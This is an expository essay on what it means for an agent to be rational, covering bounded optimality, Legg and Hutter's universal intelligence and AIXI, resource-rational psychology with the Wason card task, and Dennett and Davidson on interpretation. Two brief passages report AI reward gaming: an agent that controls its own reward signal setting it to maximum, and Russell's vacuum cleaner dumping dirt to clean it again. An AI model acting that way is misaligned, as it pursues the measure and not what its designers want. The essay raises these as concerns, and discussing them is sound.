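A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline comes, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far, and scores nothing if it has none. The best program runs the medium procedure if the deadline is known to be six seconds away, and the slow one if it is known to be eight seconds away.

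Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. The medium procedure has an even chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The main alternatives are:

- Quick alone: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Slow alone: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- Quick, then medium: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

In the last case, the deadline has a 50 per cent chance of falling between two and seven seconds, when only the quick answer is ready, and a 30 per cent chance of falling later, when the medium answer is ready too. Adding the slow procedure at the end makes no difference, because it would finish after fourteen seconds.

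More than one program reaches the maximum of 0.25, and they behave differently. If the deadline comes after four seconds, one has a poor answer and the other has none. So knowing that an agent is bounded-optimal doesn't always let an observer predict what it will do, much as Newell's observer couldn't predict whether the commuter would take the bus or the taxi.

Suppose the same procedures run on a machine that is twice as fast. The medium procedure alone is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, but the slow one is now worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. An agent that still runs only the medium procedure does better than before but is no longer bounded-optimal.

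An observer therefore can't identify bounded optimality from behaviour alone. Suppose one agent is bounded-optimal on a slow machine, and another behaves identically on a fast machine but wastes half its processing time. Only the first is bounded-optimal, even though both have the same policy. Russell scores agents purely on what they do, but judging whether an agent did as well as it could have requires some knowledge of its hardware.

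### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian also tried the theory on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a misread one 0. The machine can also put a letter in a reject bin, which is worth at least as much as misreading it. It jams if it hasn't dealt with a letter by the time the next one arrives. An existing sorter used a single neural network to read the postcodes. Russell and Subramanian simulated forty networks, assuming that slower ones were more accurate, and calculated the best sequence in which to run them.

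The sorter performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network, without any extra computing power. The sequence did better because letters arrived at irregular intervals. If the next letter came early, a quick network had already produced a guess for the current one, so the machine didn't have to reject it. The advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

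This is a very simple agent, and its designers knew how fast and how accurate each network was. Russell and Subramanian also proved a limit on how much an agent loses if it has to learn its procedures and estimate their quality from examples. For most interesting agents, though, finding the best program is likely to be too hard.

They therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Computer scientists who compare sorting algorithms usually ignore constant factors, and care more about how quickly the running time grows as the list gets longer. In the same spirit, a program l meets the looser standard if there is some constant k for which

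V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. V* is the program's worst score in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program is basically sound and at most needs a faster computer. An exhaustive search usually fails this test if some rival can manage without one, because the extra speed it needs keeps growing with the size of the problem.

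Under the looser standard, a designer can build an agent without knowing what kind of deadline it will face. The designer takes the best programs for known deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds and runs them one after another. With the three procedures above, the agent first does nothing, then runs quick, quick again, and slow. On a machine four times as fast, the quick answer is ready after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. The original machine, running quick and then medium, needs two seconds for its first answer and seven for its second. Whenever the interruption comes, the faster machine has an answer at least as good as the original's.

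The looser standard becomes a less informative test of an existing agent as k grows, because almost any respectable program might look sound on a machine a billion times faster.

### Averaging over every environment

In Russell's account, the designer chooses which environments count, so a chess computer could be bounded-optimal for chess and useless for everything else. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter try to remove this choice. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they count every environment that a computer could simulate.

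They needed a way to give goals to any agent, including one that understands no language. They used a reward signal, a number the environment sends at each step to show how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

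The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the reward the policy can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes twenty.

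Unequal weights are needed partly because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to one. The weights also build in a preference for simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Legg and Hutter use a game to illustrate the difference between intelligence and success. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, and anyone who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player will be saying yes every time. But the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because on average yes scores better on their measure, which gives more weight to environments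 in which a simple pattern continues than to those in which it suddenly breaks.

On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue does badly, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that only records which actions have worked would score higher, because it can learn something in almost any environment.

Unlike Russell, Legg and Hutter define intelligence without regard to an agent's computational resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. That seems right about intelligence, but bounded optimality is about whether the rat could have done better with the brain it has.

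Their formula is a definition rather than a practical test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds the objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

### The choice of reference machine

A more damaging problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

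Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such guarantee in general. Suppose an agent gets the maximum reward for ever if its first move is left, and nothing for ever if its first move is right. The theory's conditions allow this one environment to have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts by going left and below 0.001 if it starts by going right, however clever it is afterwards. Swapping the two rewards reverses the ranking.

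More generally, they show that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right reference machine. Conversely, AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

AIXI can go wrong because its initial beliefs depend on its reference machine, and it may never test them. Suppose the machine leads AIXI to believe that departing from a certain routine will very likely bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine gives reasonably high reward, AIXI will stick to it and never find out that this belief is false. A program that only predicts the next item in a sequence doesn't have this problem. It sees the right answer after every guess, so a poor choice of reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. *Embedded Universal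 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever converging on the best actions.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their result doesn't show that switching between sensible reference machines would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a wind-up toy. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. We could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Weighting the environments therefore means deciding which ones matter, as Russell's designer does openly.

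### Whose measure is it?

For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. An agent may contain a representation of it but doesn't have to. As the *FAIKR* notes put it, an agent may do the right thing "but it doesn't know why".

Success on a measure therefore shows that an agent is well suited to that measure, but not that it has the corresponding goal. Suppose the postal service decides that misreading an address is much worse than rejecting a letter. A human clerk told of this will start putting doubtful letters aside. The mail sorter will behave as before until an engineer changes its program, so its score will drop. Its earlier high score was evidence of what its designers wanted. To find out whether the sorter itself was pursuing anything, we would have to see how it responded to changed circumstances, as with the mouse when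 someone moves the cheese.

A low score can be just as misleading, since the agent may be pursuing a different goal well. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi similarly point out that language models can appear irrational because researchers evaluate them by different metrics from those used in training.

Legg and Hutter's approach partly avoids the problem. Different environments reward different things, so a high-scoring agent has to find out what is rewarded and adjust its behaviour. A high score is therefore better evidence of a goal than success at one fixed task, but it doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the reward signal itself or the things that usually come with it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe doesn't supply rewards, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret what happens. If the agent controlled its own reward signal, it could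 set the signal to its maximum.

Russell later became a prominent critic of giving machines fixed objectives. His main worry was that people can't write down everything they care about, so a machine that is very good at maximising what they did write down may do a lot of damage. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again is a harmless example. He proposed that machines should instead be uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Because people have no stated measure, such a machine has to work out their goals from actions that are often mistaken. Designers could set this problem aside under Russell's original definition.

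## Cognitive scientists: explaining behaviour as the best answer to a problem

Nobody has written down a performance measure for human beings, so a psychologist who wants to explain what people do as the best way of doing something has to propose what they are trying to achieve, in what surroundings, and with what limits on their thinking. If the best behaviour under those assumptions matches what people do, the assumptions may explain why they do it. Russell's engineer works in the opposite direction, starting with a problem and looking for an agent that solves it well.

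### Taking the first good option

Herbert Simon, who later built the General Problem Solver with Newell, came to this approach by criticising economics. Economists assumed an agent who knew every option, foresaw every consequence and could calculate which option was best. In a 1955 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. He later called this bounded rationality.

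His best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the example of someone who must choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, this person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

Satisficing can be the best policy when looking takes effort. Suppose that flats are worth anything from 0 to 10 points to a flat-hunter, with all values equally likely, and that she subtracts 0.2 points for the effort of each viewing. If the best flat she has seen is worth t, one more viewing improves on it by (10 − t)²/20 on average. That equals 0.2 when t is 8, so she should take the first flat worth 8 or more. If she subtracts 0.8 points per viewing, the threshold drops to 6. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011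 result by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is bounded-optimal for some decisions in which getting information uses up resources.

An estate agent who sees her take a flat worth 6.5 can't tell whether she has low standards or hates viewings.

### Anderson's six steps

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson published a procedure for finding explanations of this kind, which he called rational analysis. It has six steps:

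1. State precisely what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps.
5. Check the prediction against experimental data.
6. If the prediction is wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson distinguished two kinds of rationality. People are normatively rational if they reason by the rules of logic or probability. They are adaptively rational if their behaviour suits their environment as well as possible, even if those rules played no part in producing it. Adaptive rationality is a version of the behavioural criterion, and Anderson said his approach focused attention on what is outside the head.

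### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that became standard evidence for human irrationality. An experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule, "if there is a vowel on one side, then there is an even number on the other side", and asks which cards the participant must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

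Only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel, so the logical answer is to turn over the A and the 7. The 2 can't break the rule, whatever is on the other side. In results that Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, 46 per cent of people chose the A and the 2, 33 per cent chose only the A, and 4 per cent chose the A and the 7.

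In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) treated the puzzle as a choice of experiment, in which the aim is to learn as much as possible about which of two hypotheses is true. One hypothesis is that every vowel has an even number on its back, and the other is that letters and numbers are unrelated. They rejected the assumption behind the logical answer, that people should look only for cards that could refute the rule.

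In their everyday version, someone investigating the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick meets four people: one who has eaten tripe (like the A), one who hasn't (the K), one who feels sick (the 2) and one who feels well (the 7). The investigator has to decide which of them are worth questioning.

Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty in bits, with the formula

I = −Σ P(H) × log₂ P(H)

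over the competing hypotheses H. Two equally likely hypotheses give exactly one bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives zero. The expected information gain from a question is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer.

Suppose that one person in ten has eaten tripe, and that one in ten of those who haven't is sick anyway. The investigator starts out thinking the tripe hypothesis is as likely to be true as false.

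- The person who ate tripe is certain to be sick if the hypothesis is true, and has a 10 per cent chance of it otherwise. So there is a 55 per cent chance that they are sick, which would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 91 per cent and leave 0.44 bits of uncertainty. There is a 45 per cent chance that they are well, which would refute it and leave none. The expected gain is 1 − 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.76 bits.
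- The sick person has a 31 per cent chance of having eaten tripe, which would raise the hypothesis to 84 per cent. Otherwise it falls to 34 per cent. The expected gain is 0.16 bits.
- The person who feels well could refute the hypothesis by having eaten tripe, but there is only a 5 per cent chance of that. In the other 95 per cent of cases the hypothesis creeps up to 53 per cent. The expected gain is 0.05 bits.
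- The person who hasn't eaten tripe gives no information, because both hypotheses make the same prediction about them.

The table compares these gains with how often people turn over each card. The card frequencies come from Oaksford and Chater's analysis of 34 versions of the task with 845 participants. The last column repeats the calculation with one in two instead of one in ten.

| Card | Person | Chosen by | Gain if rare | Gain if common |
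|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ate tripe | 89% | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Feels sick | 62% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | Feels well | 25% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | Ate no tripe | 16% | 0 | 0 |

When tripe-eating and sickness are rare, ranking the cards by gain gives the same order as people's choices. Oaksford and Chater averaged the gains over the full range of low probabilities at which the 2 has a higher gain than the 7. The averages were 0.76 for the A, 0.20 for the 2, 0.09 for the 7 and 0 for the remaining card. When tripe-eating and sickness are both common, the A and the 7 have the highest gains, which matches the logical answer.

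So the explanation depends on what Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption, which is that people by default expect the things mentioned in a rule to be uncommon. They argue that this is sensible because most words for properties apply to only a few of the things around us. They also cite Anderson's separate work on how people judge causes, where the best fit came from assuming that people expect a cause to be present about 25 per cent of the time and an effect about 27 per cent.

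### Does this acquit people?

If Oaksford and Chater are right, people who turn over the A and the 2 are adaptively rational, because they are applying a good habit for learning about the world to a puzzle whose intended answer is different. The account leaves open whether they are also normatively rational, since they might be calculating probabilities or might just have learned to check the things a rule mentions.

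Oaksford and Chater suggest that the more flexibly people respond to the details of a task, the more likely it is that they are working something out instead of following a fixed habit. Kris Kirby's experiments with a rule about under-age drinking show some of this flexibility. When a card showed a 12-year-old in a bar, 76 per cent of participants turned it over to see what the child was drinking. Only 47 per cent did so when Kirby warned them in the instructions that they could lose their job for checking an innocent customer, and 86 per cent did when they could lose it for missing a guilty one. A person who had only learned to check whatever a rule mentions would have no reason to respond to these warnings.

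The account has drawn much criticism. Donald Laming argued that a correct analysis using the same kind of probability theory agrees with logic, in which case most people do get the puzzle wrong. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that the information-gain calculation used the wrong standard. One difficulty with measuring learning by uncertainty is that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis from 25 to 75 per cent, which people would call learning, and leave the uncertainty unchanged. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater replied that an equivalent measure meets Evans and Over's concern, and that Laming was mistaken. The exchange shows that we can't identify a single optimal answer until we settle what people are trying to optimise.

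### Counting the cost of thinking

Anderson's third step, which assumes as few computational limits as possible, works for a puzzle with four cards. It works less well when the optimal answer would take longer than a lifetime to compute. Lieder and Griffiths therefore borrowed bounded optimality from Russell and Subramanian and applied it to people. They call the result resource rationality. In simplified form, the best mental strategy for a given situation is

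h* = argmax [ E(u(result) | h) − E(cost | h) ], over all strategies h in H_B

where H_B is the set of strategies that a brain B can carry out, u is the value of the resulting judgement or decision, and the cost covers the time and mental effort that h uses up and that the person could have spent on something else.

People don't have to solve this equation, and doing so would usually be harder than making the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it already, leaving people with simple rules that are roughly right. They don't expect the rules to be perfect, because these processes are imperfect too.

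The formula can explain some mistakes as reasonable economies. An example is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose someone starts from a number that is 16 units off, and that each round of further thought halves the error. An error costs 1 point per unit, and a round of thought costs 1.5 points. The total cost after n rounds is 16/2ⁿ + 1.5n:

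| Rounds of thought | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total cost | 16 | 9.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |

The best strategy stops after three rounds, with an estimate that is still 2 units too close to the anchor. If the penalty for time spent thinking doubles, it stops after two rounds and is 4 units off. If the penalty for errors doubles instead, it stops after four rounds and is 1 unit off. An experimenter can therefore test the explanation by changing these penalties and checking whether the bias changes as predicted.

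In some tests of this sort, people have not behaved optimally. In one kind of experiment, participants watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. Watching for longer makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers. In 2006, Bogacz and colleagues worked out when a viewer should stop watching and answer in order to earn points at the highest rate. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people watch for too long. This test is more convincing than most because the experimenters set the goal and rewarded participants for achieving it.

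### Can the assumption of rationality ever fail?

In Anderson's sixth step, a researcher whose prediction has failed changes the goal, the environment or the computational limits and tries again, but isn't asked to give up the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. With three things to adjust, a theorist who keeps trying can probably find some problem to which the observed behaviour is the best answer, so finding one is weak evidence that people are rational.

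In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis make this charge against Bayesian models of the mind, a large family that includes Oaksford and Chater's. These models start with a prior (how likely each hypothesis is before the evidence comes in) and revise it by the rules of probability. Bowers and Davis argue that the modellers choose the priors, the goals and much else after seeing the data.

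Their clearest example is penalty kicks in football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues argued in 2009 that jumping early is optimal if goalkeepers also care about being seen to try, since letting in a goal feels worse to a keeper who stood still. That may well be true, but if goalkeepers had stood still, researchers would have called that optimal too, because it saves more penalties.

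Researchers can also choose assumptions about the environment to fit the data. Objects seen in poor contrast, as in fog, often seem to move more slowly than they do. Weiss and colleagues explained this in 2002 by supposing that people have a prior expectation that most things move slowly, and rely on it when they can't see well. Later experiments found that fast objects in poor contrast can seem to move faster than they do. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the model could fit such results with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that the only reason to believe in this prior was that it fitted the data.

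They have a similar complaint about the card task. In a related task, people hear "if A then 2" and "A", and say whether 2 follows. The same model fits 65 experiments of this type only with the assumption that A and 2 are fairly common. Oaksford and Chater answer that people take the rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the related task, and so bring different expectations to each. This is possible, but Oaksford and Chater proposed it after the results were known.

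Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, add that researchers choose tasks selectively. One group found that people judging whether a tower of blocks will fall do about as well as someone who knew Newton's physics but saw the blocks slightly inaccurately. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to weights on a balance beam, which obey the same physics. The model predicted that people would nearly always be right, but children and many adults make systematic errors, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the pivot.

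Even when researchers measure the environment beforehand, they still have some freedom in choosing a model's assumptions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem, given that a friend's favourite line was, say, line five. They took their prior from the lengths of real poems, and people's guesses seemed close to optimal. But they also assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. In a collection of favourite passages, Marcus and Davis found that most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common. Someone who knew this would take seriously the possibility that the poem ends at line five, so the optimal guesses would be quite different.

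Frank (2013), who builds Bayesian models himself, reasonably argues that claims of optimality strike so many people as unfalsifiable because researchers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently of each other. Bowers and Davis also cite Jones and Love's (2011) complaint that modellers seldom compare their model with others that make different assumptions and might fit just as well.

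### Rationality as a tool

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), Griffiths, Chater and colleagues reply that they assume people are optimal in order to generate explanations, and are not usually trying to prove it. Aerodynamics similarly helps to explain the shape of a bird's wing without describing the bird's muscles. A model is then a claim about which problem people are solving, and experiments can refute it.

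They distinguish a model from the framework in which researchers build it. Only the model can be false. A mistaken model of the card task doesn't refute Bayesian modelling in general, just as one mistaken explanation of a beak doesn't refute the theory of evolution by natural selection. A framework succeeds if it keeps producing models that make correct new predictions, and fails if those models need constant patching. Griffiths and colleagues add that rival frameworks have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to state theirs openly. *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) likewise responds to Marcus and Davis by defending probabilistic models as a useful method, though not the only one.

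This is a good defence of the research, but accepting it means giving up the point that matters most for the behavioural criterion. If researchers assume optimality to get started, a model's success is evidence about people's goals and surroundings, given that they are rational, but not separate evidence that they are rational. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, also doubt that the modest reading matches what modellers have published. In one model of word recognition, the assumptions changed from version to version, and only the claim that readers are near-optimal stayed the same.

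Lieder and Griffiths allow revision to end with the conclusion that people fall short. Researchers may stop once they have made reasonable attempts to model people's limits accurately from the available evidence, even if behaviour is still far from the prediction. How much this helps depends on who decides what counts as reasonable. A resource-rational model also makes more predictions than a rational analysis, because it covers how people reach an answer and how long they take, so it can be wrong in more ways. But it also lets theorists adjust their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes.

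Researchers still disagree about the card task. In *Optimal data selection*, a later review of the evidence, Oaksford and Chater conclude that "some version" of their model still gives the best account of it. Supporters will take this as a sign that the framework is productive, but critics will ask which version would have counted as a failure.

### Cohen's argument that experiments cannot convict

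The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in 1981, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, that nobody should expect such a failure. To call an answer wrong, an experimenter needs a standard of good reasoning. Cohen held that this standard can only come from systematising ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are acceptable. He compared this to how linguists work out a grammar from native speakers' judgements about sentences. A linguist may find that an English speaker has made a mistake, but could hardly discover that English speakers in general have the wrong grammar for English. In the same way, Cohen argued, experimenters can't use a standard drawn from human intuitions to show that human competence in reasoning is faulty.

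Experiments could still show that people had made mistakes because of a passing distraction or illusion, or had never learned the relevant mathematics. They could also show that the experimenter had applied the wrong standard, which is what Oaksford and Chater later said about the card task.

Bowers and Davis work through a medical example that shows both the appeal of the argument and its limits. One 30-year-old man in 200 has lung cancer. A blood test detects 99.5 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy men. Of 1,000 men this age, about 5 have cancer and test positive, and so do about 10 of the 995 who are healthy, so a man who tests positive has about a one in three chance of having cancer. But when David Eddy put a problem of this type to 100 doctors, 95 gave roughly the test's detection rate, as though the rarity of the disease made no difference.

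Cohen could say that these doctors lacked training, not competence. Many people accept the right answer once someone counts out the cases for them, which suggests they had the relevant intuitions all along. But some gamblers go on believing that red is due after a run of black, however long they reflect on it. Cohen has to say either that they haven't reflected enough, in which case no amount of stubbornness would count against the theory, or that the belief is correct for them.

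His argument also depends on intuition being the standard of rationality, whereas Russell's standard is results, which can be checked without consulting anyone's intuitions. For example, casino gamblers who raise their stakes because they think red is due will, on average, lose more money.

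## Dennett and Davidson: being a rational agent as being interpretable as one

Cohen argued that experiments could never show human competence in reasoning to be faulty. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended the broader claim that nothing can have beliefs and desires unless it is largely rational, because to have them is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. If it is right, anything we can reliably interpret as a rational agent is one.

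### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or stances, that a chess player might use to predict a computer's next move. In the physical stance, the player starts from the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. In the design stance, the player assumes that the machine will work as designed and predicts its move from that design, for example by following the program's instructions by hand. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

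The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has the goal of winning, has information about the position, and will make the best move it can. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the strategy into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
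4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting on its left and cheese on its right. An observer credits the mouse with beliefs about where each is, a desire for food and a desire to avoid danger, and predicts that it will go right. The observer doesn't need to know anything about how mice behave in experiments.

In the second step, the observer starts by assuming that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. In the third, the observer starts by ascribing basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. These rules give Dennett's observer less freedom than Dietterich's observer, who could explain Garfield's raid on the refrigerator by saying that Garfield expected it to explode.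 Dennett's observer has no reason to ascribe that belief unless something in Garfield's experience suggested an explosion.

Predictions from the intentional stance are often incomplete. In a typical chess position, the stance may only narrow the computer's many legal moves to about half a dozen reasonable ones. It also doesn't predict blunders caused by flaws in the program.

In 1971, Dennett declined to argue about whether a computer really had beliefs, since the predictions would be the same whatever we called its information and goals. Ten years later he went further and held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

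### What a Martian physicist would miss

This view seems to count too many things as rational agents. As Dennett pointed out, we could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. He excluded the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. But how much an observer learns from the stance depends on what the observer can predict without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. For them, people would be as easy to predict as the lectern is for us. Would people then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

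Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, but the Martians' physics doesn't group them together.

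He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, say that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying wine. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing about beliefs and desires.

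In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. His example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter description exists, the frame contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has found it.

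A sentence is enough to describe a perfect frame. If the printer reverses some of the dots at random, the description also has to identify those dots. The measure of uncertainty that Oaksford and Chater used for the card task gives the average number of bits this takes:

| Dots reversed | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits. When the printer reverses a quarter of the dots, mentioning the bars still shortens the description, so the pattern is still there. When it reverses half, mentioning the bars no longer shortens the description, so the pattern is gone.

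On this account, beliefs and desires give a short description of most of what a person does, and mistakes are noise. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in describing real forces. He calls his position mild realism. It falls between the view of Jerry Fodor, who expected to find beliefs as structures in the brain, and that of Paul Churchland, who denied that beliefs exist. Millhouse (2021) proposes a more strongly realist test, on which a system clearly has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern.

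For something to be an agent, a description of it in terms of beliefs and desires has to capture something that simpler descriptions leave out. A short description isn't enough, since a pendulum's swing can also be described briefly. Mrs Gardner's telephone call is a good reason to think that descriptions of people in terms of beliefs and desires meet this requirement.

### Davidson's interpreter

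If a man standing under a tree wants to stay dry, he probably believes it is raining. His standing there is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett notes that asking him doesn't solve the problem, because his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth.

Davidson pointed out that his answer also has to be in a language we understand. In a series of essays from the 1970s, he asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or translator. He called this radical interpretation. Suppose an interpreter notices that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" on some occasions and rejects it on others. The interpreter doesn't know what the sentence means or what Kurt believed on those occasions, though knowing either would let them work out the other.

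Davidson's solution was to assume that Kurt is mostly right. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining around him and rejects it when it is dry, the sentence probably means that it is raining. The interpreter also assumes that Kurt's beliefs mostly fit together and that his choices mostly make sense in light of them. Philosophers call these assumptions the principle of charity. After interpreting enough sentences this way, the interpreter can recognise Kurt's mistakes, for instance when he says "Es regnet" because a neighbour's hose is spraying the window.

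Charity in this sense is necessary for interpreting Kurt, not a kindness to him. If he could be wrong about almost everything, "Es regnet" could mean anything, and nothing he did would favour one reading over another. Dennett similarly argues that even if everything in Democritus's physics was false, Democritus must have had a huge number of true beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

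Davidson applied the idea more narrowly than Dennett. He argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs, which excludes the mouse. He also held that the beliefs and desires that explain an action are among its causes.

### Does being interpretable make something rational?

We can set out the interpretationist argument as follows:

1. To explain behaviour by reasons, an observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires.
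2. Any single action fits many combinations of beliefs and desires.
3. An observer can narrow these down only by assuming that the subject is mostly right about its surroundings and mostly acts sensibly on what it believes and wants.
4. So an observer has to treat anything they can interpret as largely rational.
5. Having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable in this way, so no further fact could show that a fully successful interpretation was mistaken.
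6. So anything an observer can successfully interpret is largely rational.

The first four steps are about what an observer has to assume, and an unavoidable assumption can still be false. But this one can be tested. Dennett explains how with a comparison to codebreaking, which he credits to the computer scientist John McCarthy. Suppose a codebreaker assumes that a message is in English, with each letter replaced by another. The message "XQZ" could then be "cat", "dog" or "the", so it is too short to test the assumption. But a full page will hardly ever produce sensible English in two unrelated ways, and a page of random letters won't produce it at all. If the codebreaker gets a page of sensible English, that is very strong evidence that the assumption was right. Similarly, if we can interpret a long and varied stretch of behaviour as rational, and our interpretation keeps making correct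 predictions, that is good evidence that the system is rational.

This gives us a weaker version of the conclusion without the fifth step, which turns strong evidence into proof and is harder to defend. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's concession that if we discovered that some people were "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians", it would upset what we thought we knew about who has beliefs. Stich objects that, on Dennett's theory, it shouldn't, because the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else.

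Dennett could answer that the pattern is real but belongs to the Martian at the controls, just as a ventriloquist's jokes don't belong to the dummy. That seems to me to describe the case correctly, but it means an observer can't tell whose rationality the behaviour reveals without finding out what is controlling it.

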